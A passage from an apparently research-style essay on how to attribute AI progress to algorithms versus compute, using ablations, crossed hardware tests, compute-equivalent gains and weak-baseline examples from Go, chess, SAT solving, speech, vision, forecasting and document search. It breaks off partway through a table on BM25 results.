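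This happened because DeepMind had built everything else to work with the networks. AlphaGo's rollouts contained less handcrafted Go knowledge than those of the best older programs. It also had no opening book and didn't use a shortcut for estimating move values that was standard in most Monte Carlo Go programs. A team without neural networks would have kept these features and improved them. Crazy Stone is a fairer baseline for the old method, but it came from a different developer and ran on different hardware, so comparing AlphaGo with it brings back the confounders that the ablation was meant to remove.

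An ablation can also understate how much a part contributes. The version of AlphaGo without a policy network still had a value network that had learned from the policy network's games against itself. If nobody had ever built a policy network, this value network would not have existed in the same form, and the loss would probably have been more than 813 points.

Ablations can also underestimate a part's contribution when another part does the same job. Suppose a system scores 80 with either or both of two such parts and 50 with neither. Removing either one leaves the score at 80, so two separate ablations would make both look useless, although removing both would lower the score by 30 points. The shortcut that AlphaGo left out is a real example. Silver and colleagues found that it and similar tricks gave no apparent benefit once the policy network was guiding the search. Testing them only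 in AlphaGo would make them look useless, even though older programs relied on them.

AlphaGo's value network and rollouts were also partly redundant. Removing only the value network lowered the program's rating by 474 Elo points, and removing only the rollouts lowered it by 713, for a total of 1,187. Removing both lowered it by 1,373, but the program then had no way to judge positions, so it also had to stop searching. When parts overlap like this, the sum of the losses from removing each one alone understates their combined effect, and the sum of the gains from adding each one alone overstates it, as with the changes to language models that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

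The reader also depends on what developers choose to test and publish. DeepMind published ratings and win rates for all seven versions of AlphaGo, and later released ablations of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein structures. But the AlexNet paper gives no figure for the effect of dropout. Teams have good reason to test the part they invented and less reason to test duller parts, such as cleaner data.

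Selective publication is especially harmful when results are noisy. If a team tests 20 useless parts, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of showing a convincing effect by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one part will look valuable. A reader who sees only that result cannot tell it from a real one. Repeating the test with new seeds would usually expose the error, as would a list of every ablation the team ran.

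Finally, an ablation can only replace a method with one that already exists, whereas researchers who lacked that method would have kept looking for others. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. Programmers changed their main method during that time. GnuGo, which uses the best search methods from before Monte Carlo tree search, had a rating of 431 in DeepMind's tournament, nearly 1,500 points below Crazy Stone. Replacing Crazy Stone's tree search with GnuGo's methods would have measured the advantage of tree search over earlier methods, but not over whatever Go programmers might have tried next.

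In AlphaGo's case, the likely substitute was a rival's neural network. Without DeepMind, the strongest program of 2016 might well have been a version of Zen that kept all its handcrafted knowledge and used a network weaker than AlphaGo's. DeepMind's tournament included no version of AlphaGo that resembled such a program.

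## Comparing old and new methods at equal compute

An ablation puts the old method into the new system, among parts that the old method's developers never chose. Comparing two complete systems avoids this problem if both get the same amount of compute. But it isn't obvious what that amount should be. Programmers in the 1990s wrote for computers hundreds or thousands of times slower than today's, and a new program's lead on a slow computer may be quite different from its lead on a fast one.

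In a crossed test, the experimenter runs both methods on both kinds of hardware. The four scores form a table like the invented one in the first section. They show how much the new method adds on each kind of hardware, how much the new hardware adds to each method, and how strongly the two interact.

### Christiano's question about chess engines

Chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, suit a crossed test because many old ones still run and rating lists go back to the 1980s. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a good crossed test. He wanted to know how much of the engines' progress came from better software, from bigger computers, and from software better adapted to bigger computers.

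Christiano proposed two matches. In one, the old engine plays on its original hardware while the experimenter cuts the new engine's compute until the two play equally well. In the other, the new engine plays on modern hardware while the experimenter raises the old engine's compute until it plays as well as the new one. Suppose the new engine needs only 1 per cent of the old computer's compute in the first match, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's compute in the second. The software has improved a hundredfold on the hardware the old programmers were writing for. The remaining factor of 100 in the second match comes from adaptation to bigger computers.

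The match on old hardware can understate progress, because few people still try to write the best possible engine for a slow computer. Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that engines had gained from big computers, such as tables of solved endgames, because an old engine's developers lacked the computing power to produce it.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) tested a modern chess engine on the equivalent of old hardware. IBM's Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hippke found that Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016, could play at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz home computer from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) corrected the year to 1997 by using Stockfish's own speed on old processors instead of the processors' general speed ratings. Engines of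 the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006, so the newer software was worth roughly nine years of progress.

Hippke also measured how Stockfish 8's rating fell as its compute shrank. In this table, compute falls by a factor of 16 from each row to the next.

| Positions examined per move | Elo | Loss from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
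| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

The same proportional improvement in hardware can therefore add 97 points or 899. The figures are noisy, and the curve differs between engines. Another engine, Houdini 3, kept gaining 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 at around 1 million.

Running an old engine on new hardware proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, also from 2021, Hippke matched Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, against a current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. That result showed that the gap was large but not how large. Hippke therefore compared two more closely matched engines, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, while good home computers had become only 8 times faster in those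 eight years.

With 8 times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the two versions on an independent rating list. It is 30 per cent of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's tests against itself, which tend to inflate differences. Hippke concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 per cent of the progress.

This probably overstates the share of compute. Both gaps are meant to compare the engines on equal hardware, so the gain from faster computers comes on top of them. Moving Stockfish 3 to the 2021 computer adds 189 points. Replacing it there with Stockfish 13 adds another 379 or 631, depending on which gap is used, if the gap is the same on that machine. The hardware's share is then 33 or 23 per cent. Measured in doublings of compute, the hardware supplied three and the software was worth five, which makes the hardware's share 38 per cent. Hippke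 tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less and did not run Stockfish 13 on the 2013 computer, so it is unknown how much the software gain depends on the hardware.

### A test with all four combinations

The most complete crossed test comes from outside AI, in SAT solving. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Many problems in planning and hardware checking can be written in this form. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three old solvers and three new ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas.

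| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

With the best solver chosen for each combination of software and computer, the old software solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 93 on the new one, while the new software solved 106 and 195. The new software therefore added 33 formulas on the old computer and 102 on the new one. This interaction remains if the gains are multiplied instead of added, since multiplying them predicts only 135 formulas for the new software on the new computer. These results may understate the interaction, because no solver could score above 200.

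Fichte and colleagues conclude that software mattered at least as much as hardware, since new solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Their table also shows the adaptation that Christiano asked about. Among the modern solvers, Glucose was the best on the 1999 computer and the worst on the 2019 one, while MapleSat went from last to first. Siege, the newest of the old solvers, also went from last in its group to first. Someone who compared only Grasp and Siege would find that seven years of research had made solvers worse if they used the 1999 computer, and better if they used the 2019 one.

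The choice of formulas and solvers affects these numbers. Fichte and colleagues wanted formulas that would challenge modern solvers without being far too hard for the old computer, and harder or easier ones would have changed the gaps. They also had to use solvers that still ran. The source code of Siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, a well-known solver, would not start on a modern system.

### The rating jump of 2008

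Existing records can sometimes partly substitute for a crossed test. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated engines since 1984, and its best rating rose steadily until 2008, when it jumped by about four years' worth of progress. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, replaced Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list at the same time as the association moved some engines from a 1.2-gigahertz computer with 256 megabytes of memory to a 2.4-gigahertz one with 2 gigabytes.

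AI Impacts relies on a 2013 analysis by Katja Grace. Two other rating lists had kept their hardware the same, and their records also jumped when the new Rybka appeared, so better software caused part of the rise. But the Swedish record jumped roughly 120 points further, which is also how much the average engine on the Swedish list gained at the time. The new hardware is the natural explanation for a gain shared by so many engines.

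The other lists act as a control group because they show how the new engine performed without new hardware. Hippke, answering a reader, attributed the jump to a quirk of the Swedish list, which could explain the extra 120 points but not the large jumps on the other lists. The split between engine and hardware is still approximate, because if Deep Rybka 3 made better use of the new computer than the average engine did, some of its gain came from the combination of the two.

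### NNUE, an import tested on the same hardware

Chess also offers an unusually clean test of an imported technique. A chess engine searches ahead through possible moves and uses an evaluation to score the positions it reaches. Until August 2020, the evaluation in the engine Stockfish was a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts. That month, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE as an alternative to the formula and kept the same kind of search.

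The network came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *EUNN*, Nasu (2018) aimed for an evaluation that was more flexible than those of the leading shogi programs but just as fast. Those programs added up learned weights for groups of three pieces. The sum is quick to compute, but it can't directly express that an arrangement of pieces is useful in some situations but not others. Convolutional networks like AlphaGo's can express this, but most shogi programs that used them needed GPUs.

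Nasu made the network fast enough for an ordinary processor by avoiding repeated calculations. Each of the network's 125,388 inputs records whether a particular piece stands on a particular square while the player's own king stands on another. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program keeps the first layer's result from the previous position, subtracts the weights for inputs that have switched off and adds the weights for those that have switched on. The first layer holds over 99.9 per cent of the network's 32 million weights, so most of the network takes little computation to run. Nasu chose the size of the remaining layers so that a shogi program could examine as many positions per second as before.

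Nasu's paper contains no experiments, but Stockfish's developers ran large ones. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the version with the network scored 63 per cent against the version with the handwritten formula in 60,000 very fast games, a gain of 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo points. In 40,000 games with twice the time and eight processor threads, the gain was 89.5 points. Both versions had the same hardware and thinking time, so neither faster computers nor a change in the rest of the engine can explain the result.

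Giving the old and new methods equal time is a stricter test than giving them an equal number of positions, because it takes the network's slower speed into account. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish examined only about half as many positions per second with the network. The better evaluation more than made up for the shallower search.

The test also shows that the network accounts for only part of the gain in the next release. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the new version about 130 points ahead of Stockfish 11. If the ratings are comparable, about 90 of those points came from the network and 40 from other changes.

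The import is nearly clean, but the games held only playing compute equal, not training compute. The developers trained the network on evaluations of millions of positions, each from a search of moderate depth, and an engine with a handwritten formula doesn't need that data. Such data is the kind of knowledge from big computers that Christiano hoped to exclude. But Stockfish's developers had also used a great deal of compute to tune the old formula through large numbers of test games.

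The gain from the network also depends somewhat on the hardware, according to Stockfish's announcement. Nasu designed the network around instructions that let modern processors handle many small numbers at once. Hippke had found a similar pattern with Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a much larger network. At the speed of a 1990s home computer, Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well.

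The gain from the network was equal to only a little over a year of Stockfish's average progress. According to the announcement of Stockfish 14, the engine had improved by about 80 points a year over the previous five years, though that average includes the network's own contribution.

The gap later widened to about 250 points, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in *SF wiki exploration* on the chess site Lichess. The developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in August 2023. Much of the increase from 90 to 250 points came from work done after the import, including better network designs and a collaboration with the Leela Chess Zero team, so only the original 90 points measure what the borrowed method brought at the time.

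### Compute-equivalent gain

Elo points suit games, but researchers who study language models usually express an improvement as a reduction in compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 10^17, then f(10^18) is 10.

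Christiano's two matches measure this function at two points. In the example above, f is 100 at the compute of the old computer and 10,000 at the much larger amount that the old engine needs to catch up with the modern one. One measurement is enough if f is constant, but for a scale-dependent method, a measurement applies only to the level of compute at which it was made. f is undefined if the old method stops improving before it reaches the target, because no amount of compute will get it there. Grasp may be close to its limit, since twenty years of better hardware let it solve only three more formulas.

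The definition counts operations, not money, because prices combine several kinds of progress. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, discusses nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, a nearly 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that this saving might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tighter engineering and 8 from better data. These are rough guesses that Byrnes chose to check an argument, but they show how little of a fall in price may be due to the learning method.

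### Small gains that overlap

A statistical study by Ho and colleagues had estimated that algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but the known innovations seemed far too small to account for that gain. To investigate, Gundlach and colleagues built old and new designs, trained them on the same web text, split into tokens the same way, and compared them using compute-equivalent gains.

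The researchers scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In one set of experiments, they took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. For each version they tried several learning rates, which set how far training adjusts the network at each step. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

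| Change to the Transformer | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting weights, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two formulas for a unit's output | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
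| A different schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

None of these changes saves even half of the compute, and their savings overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer by undoing the changes to rescaling, position encoding, unit formula and schedule together. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

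The larger shortfall mentioned in the first section, 7.9 instead of 21.7, also includes the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. Dividing out the later refinements leaves a factor of about 6 for the switch in both cases (21.7/3.55 and 7.9/1.33). So nearly all of the shortfall comes from the refinements overlapping with one another, and very little from their overlap with the Transformer.

The researchers compare the effect to putting the engine of a Model T into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in the Model T, so such a test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. AlphaGo's rollouts raised the same problem, because they were weaker than those of older programs that relied only on rollouts.

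However, the size of the overlap depends on how one reads the data. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from smooth curves fitted to many training runs. Using individual runs instead, Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of 2.7 over the Retro Transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM. The refinements' combined gain is then much closer to the predicted 3.55. The finding that each refinement is small is more secure than the estimate of how much they overlap.

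### A lead that grows with compute

If every innovation's effect were this small at every scale, the 22,000-fold estimate would be very hard to explain. The researchers therefore trained families of Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to about 20 million. For each family, they tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the best rate.

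The Transformer's advantage in the first section was 7.9 times at the easy target, a loss of 5.3, and 29 times at the hard target, a loss of 4.4. The gap grows because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Training cannot remove 1.9 of the loss, which reflects the unpredictability of the text itself. The rest shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and C^(−0.093) for the Transformer, where C is compute. Ten times the compute therefore removes 14 per cent of this remainder for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the Transformer.

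Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute-equivalent gain gives

f(C) = constant × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ constant × C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The Retro Transformer's exponent, −0.089, is very close to the modern Transformer's, so the refinements made since 2017 give nearly the same gain at every scale in the experiments. Changing the rule for adjusting weights also had little effect on the exponent. Most of the growth in this advantage comes from the original switch to the Transformer.

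Extending the curves to 2017 compute levels, when the Transformer appeared, gives the Transformer an advantage of about 77-fold over the LSTM. The advantage grows to 352-fold at 2023 levels, but this comparison uses an early Transformer and an early rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. The LSTM would be further behind a modern Transformer.

That early rule, published in 2020 by Kaplan and colleagues, put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and data equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much this correction improved efficiency and found that the benefit also depends on scale, but in a different way. It shrinks as compute rises towards the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, then grows again. A laboratory could therefore have tested both rules at moderate scale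 and reasonably concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

The largest figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the data, since the experiments used only around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP. In the main calculation, all the innovations together improve efficiency 3,360-fold by 2023. With the measured result at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The statistical error on each exponent is much smaller, at most 0.001, but the researchers expect larger errors from the choice of settings, the data and the assumed floor. The switch to the Transformer and the correction of 2022 still account for most of the progress across the range from 485 to 35,860, so the ranking of causes is more certain than the total gain.

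The total also leaves out the benefit of better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. For some designs, they took the benefit from other studies. Byrnes adds that the total omits methods for handling long texts, which are probably important. Counting FLOP also misses techniques that make chips do the same operations faster. The Transformer has an advantage of this kind, because a GPU can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order.

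### Why "technique or compute?" has no single answer

When a method's advantage varies with scale, its share of the credit depends on whether we count it before or after the increase in compute. Suppose a field increases its compute a thousandfold and also adopts a new method. At the old budget, the new method performs as well as the old one would with 8 times the compute. At the new budget, that multiple is 100. Achieving the whole improvement with the old method would therefore take 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 times the original compute.

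If the field changes method first, the method contributes a factor of 8 and the hardware a factor of 12,500. If the hardware comes first, it contributes a factor of 1,000 and the method a factor of 100. Measured in logarithms, so that the shares add up, the method's share is 18 per cent when it comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. These numbers are invented, but the method's advantage grows at about the same rate as the Transformer's over the LSTM.

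Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a real example, using the larger estimates from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms improved efficiency 21,400-fold if compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The larger number measures what researchers' ideas achieved in practice, while the smaller one is a better guide to how much those ideas would help a laboratory with a fixed set of chips.

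Measured progress also depends on which old method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. They assume that this design doubles efficiency at every scale. If the models grow with the usual compute budgets, their advantage over the LSTM rises by about 63 per cent a year. The same models' advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so progress by that measure is zero. The best method currently in use is a more informative reference for predicting what new research will add than one people stopped using years ago.

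The fixed doubling may not be realistic. Forethought cites two later studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts grows with compute, though they disagree on its size. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10^20 FLOP. Other improvements become less useful as compute increases. Forethought cites research in which filtering the training data helps small runs but loses its value with more compute, until it is best not to filter at all. A small-scale test could therefore underestimate or overestimate the benefit of an imported technique at larger scales.

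### Whether the LSTM was at its best

Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's growing lead against one particular LSTM, and a stronger one might have kept up better. They used a standard one-layer design, based on the best published settings from before the Transformer, and found that two layers did worse at every size. They left out dropout, a recommended technique, because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in their test. They did not try LSTM designs from after 2018.

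The researchers had little published work to guide them in scaling LSTMs, whereas people had spent years learning how to scale Transformers. They admit that better settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows. In a similar case, researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found that the difference is small with the right settings.

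## Checking that the old method had the same data and tuning

A comparison at equal compute still misleads if researchers spent months tuning the new method but copied the old method's score from an earlier paper. The old method would have scored higher with the same tuning, so readers credit the new method with too much of the difference. Researchers call an under-tuned old method a weak baseline, and the LSTM that scored below the Transformer may have been one.

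Suppose an old method scored 60 in a ten-year-old paper and a new one scores 70. Someone then retrains the old method with today's data and settings, and it scores 68, so the new method adds only 2 points under the same conditions. If better settings would have given 68 ten years ago, the original score was too low and most of the jump never happened. If the other 8 points come from data or training tricks that appeared later, they are real progress, but the new method didn't cause them.

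### What the two methods should share

Both methods should be trained on the same examples, including any used in the new method's pretraining (training on general material before the task itself).

The old and new methods should also get the same number of attempts at finding good settings, scored on examples kept apart from the final test. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten rules for adjusting a language model's weights this way. Earlier papers had reported that newer rules trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best of them were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

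The training recipe covers other choices about how a network learns, such as the number of passes through the data and the use of shifted or cropped copies of images. Using the same recipe for both methods favours the one it was designed for. It is fairer to find the best recipe for each method, but this takes more work, and someone has to decide when to stop looking.

Finally, both methods need to be run with several random seeds. If a method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 0.8 points above the mean. A team that compares the best of its own ten runs with a rival's only run therefore gains about 0.8 points on average from luck.

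### Speech recognition in 2011 and 2012

Deep networks did well on most of these checks when researchers brought them into speech recognition. Speech recognisers at the time cut speech into short slices called frames. A hidden Markov model handled the order and timing of the sounds, and a language model estimated how likely different sequences of words were. The acoustic model scored how well each possible sound fitted a frame. It was usually a Gaussian mixture, which describes each sound as a blend of bell curves.

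In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixture with a deep network. On Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. Both systems learned from the same 309 hours of speech and used the same language model.

Researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM then pooled their results in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012). The table shows the percentage error rates the paper reported for both methods.

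| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixture | Deep network | Gaussian mixture with more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | |
| Bing voice search (whole sentences) | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | | 12.3 | 16.0 |
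| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | |

On Switchboard, the old method needed more than six times as much training speech to roughly match the deep network. That version of the old method also had two advantages the deep network lacked, because it adapted to each speaker and combined the results of several passes over the recording.

Tuning probably favoured the old method too. Researchers had spent decades improving the Gaussian system, which had carefully engineered inputs and a final stage of training aimed at reducing recognition errors. The Microsoft researchers had developed their network's recipe for Bing voice search and applied it to Switchboard without changes. The network still made fewer errors on every task in the table, with reductions ranging from a third on Switchboard to about 7 per cent on broadcast news.

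The comparison did not equalise compute. Training the networks was slow even with GPUs, which made it ten to a hundred times faster. But model size is a poor explanation for the improvement, because after the researchers removed the smallest weights, the Switchboard network had 15.2 million left, about half as many parameters as the Gaussian system it beat.

Hinton and colleagues also list the intermediate systems on Switchboard's first test set, which help to show what in the network mattered.

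| Acoustic model | Word error, per cent |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 27.4 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 29.4 |
| The same, with five neighbouring frames on each side | 25.7 |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 19.6 |
| The same, after matching sounds to frames again | 18.6 |
| The same, without its smallest weights | 18.5 |

A shallow network that saw one frame at a time did worse than the Gaussian mixture. Adding neighbouring frames to its input reduced the error by 3.7 points. Making the network deeper while keeping the same number of parameters reduced it by another 6.1 points.

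These results shifted some of the credit from one part of the imported technique to others. The networks' new feature was a pretraining stage, in which each layer first learned to model the sound without transcripts. On Switchboard, this stage improved the result by less than one point. Hinton and colleagues concluded that most of the gain came from using the neighbouring frames and from predicting thousands of variants of each sound that depend on the sounds around it. Gaussian recognisers already used such variants, so the networks succeeded partly because they adopted a practice of the old method.

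The evidence had looked weaker on TIMIT, a small set of recordings where researchers first tried the deep networks. A network beat the best published results, but at about the same time another group achieved a similar improvement by applying techniques from large recognisers to the old approach. A Gaussian system with more advanced training has an error of 21.7 per cent in the list of TIMIT results, against 22.4 per cent for a deep network with the same type of input. Networks given less processed sound reached 20.5 per cent. Someone who compared the first network only with the older published scores would have overestimated its advantage over the old approach.

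### A 1989 network with modern training

In 2022, Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading handwritten digits, then improved it step by step with newer training techniques. The original network had made 102 mistakes on 2,007 test images. The rebuilt one made 82 before any improvements, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the original images seem to be lost and Karpathy used shrunken images from a later collection.

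Karpathy kept the number of training images and the network's layout the same. Replacing the formula that measured the network's error raised the number of mistakes from 82 to 87. Switching to AdamW lowered it to 72. Training on copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel lowered it to 43, and adding dropout along with a simpler formula for each unit's output lowered it to 32. Together, these modern techniques removed about 60 per cent of the mistakes.

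Karpathy also tried a larger training set, with and without these techniques.

| Mistakes on 2,007 images | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Training similar to 1989 | 82 | 54 |
| Modern training | 32 | 24 |

The gains overlap if we count mistakes. More data removed 28 mistakes and better training removed 50, but together they removed 58 instead of 78. If we multiply the proportions of mistakes that each change left, the two together should leave about 21, which is close to the actual 24. Shifted copies of an image give some of the same benefit as extra images, so we should expect some overlap.

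Karpathy reported one run for each step, and chance alone would typically move a count of 82 mistakes by about 9. The rise from 82 to 87 may therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 82 to 32 is much too large for chance alone to explain. Karpathy also watched the test score while choosing the changes, which tends to make the final result look better than it should.

The techniques also needed 80 passes through the data instead of 23, which would have lengthened training on the 1989 workstation from three days to almost twelve. After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. Several later inventions, such as residual connections, mainly help much larger networks, so he expected further large gains to require a bigger network and a bigger computer.

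Anyone who compared a new digit reader with the published 1989 score would credit the new reader with gains the old network could also have made. Karpathy tried a Transformer with about the same parameter count and computation as the old network, and it did worse than the improved convolutional network.

### Transformers for images

Transformers came to image recognition from language. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into square patches and fed them to a Transformer as if they were words. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, the Transformer did slightly worse than residual networks of similar size. After pretraining on 300 million images, it labelled 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, against 87.54 per cent for the best residual network with the same pretraining, and used less compute. The Transformer's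 advantage therefore depended on the amount of training data.

Later researchers found ways to make Transformers do well when trained only on ImageNet. Touvron, Cord and colleagues reached 79.8 per cent accuracy with a small Transformer in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020). Comparisons usually listed ResNet-50, a residual network of similar size from 2015, at about 76 per cent, so importing the Transformer seemed to add almost 4 points.

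In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50 with a modern recipe too. ResNet-50 scored 79.8 per cent after 300 passes through the data, as many passes as the Transformer had been given, and 80.4 per cent after 600. The 4-point lead had come from the recipe. The random seed could not explain a gap that large, since scores across 100 seeds had a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points.

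*A ConvNet for the 2020s*, by Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), separated the effect of the training recipe from that of the network's design. A modern recipe raised ResNet-50 from 76.1 to 78.8 per cent. The researchers then changed the network one feature at a time, often copying choices that had arrived with Transformers, such as having each unit process a larger area of the image. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, scored 82.0 per cent, compared with 81.3 for Swin, a Transformer of similar size. ConvNeXt does not use attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, which lets every patch use information from other patches. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the recipe and some to design choices that work without attention.

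The imported technique still deserves some credit, because convolutional networks had existed for decades and their designers made many of these changes only after Transformers had drawn attention to them. ConvNeXt's small lead over Swin also calls for caution, because ConvNeXt's designers chose each change by looking at ImageNet accuracy, and Swin was not refined in the same way for that comparison.

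Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested whether Transformers outperform convolutional networks at very large scale. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, they pretrained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. The best network scored 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as Transformers with comparable compute. On this measure, data and compute account for most of the improvement that had seemed to come from large Transformers. Because Transformers handle images and text in the same way, they may have other advantages that ImageNet doesn't test.

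### Transformers for forecasting

Researchers also adapted Transformers to predict long series of numbers, such as electricity use or road traffic. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared these Transformers with a linear model that predicts each future value as a weighted sum of recent ones. The linear model did better on nine standard datasets, often by a wide margin.

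Part of the explanation was that many of the older baselines predicted one step ahead and then used that prediction to make the next, so their errors built up over a long forecast. The Transformers and the linear model both predicted all the steps at once, which suggests that much of the Transformers' apparent gain had come from this way of forecasting. Zeng and colleagues also shuffled the order of the input values and found that this hardly reduced the accuracy of most of the Transformers, even though order should matter a great deal in a time series.

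Nie, Nguyen and colleagues replied with a better Transformer in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022). It groups neighbouring values into patches, much as image Transformers do. Its squared error was about 21 per cent lower than that of the best earlier Transformers, and it generally beat the linear model too, though by less. Simhayev, Rasul and Rogge (2023), in *Yes, Transformers are Effective for Time Series Forecasting*, found that a Transformer beat the linear model on traffic, electricity and exchange rates when each forecast used only the past of its own series.

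These replies show that Transformers can help with forecasting. They don't justify the credit that the earlier papers claimed, because the models in those papers still do worse than a weighted sum in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

### Document search before and after BERT

In document search, one critic first rejected an imported technique and later accepted it. Search programs rank documents by how well they match a query. A standard older method, BM25, gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. An extension called RM3 searches once, treats the top results as relevant, adds words from them to the query and searches again. During the 2010s, after neural networks had succeeded with images and language, researchers tried many kinds for search, hoping they would recognise a match even when the query and the document use different words.

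Jimmy Lin, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, doubted that neural methods had helped much where training data was limited. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), he re-examined two recent papers without naming them. Both used news articles and queries from a 2004 search contest and measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results.

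Lin tuned the old methods by brute force, trying 760 combinations of settings for BM25 and 27,500 for RM3. The table shows the results from the better of two ways of tuning RM3.

| Average precision | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Best older method in the paper | 0.2865 | 0.250 |
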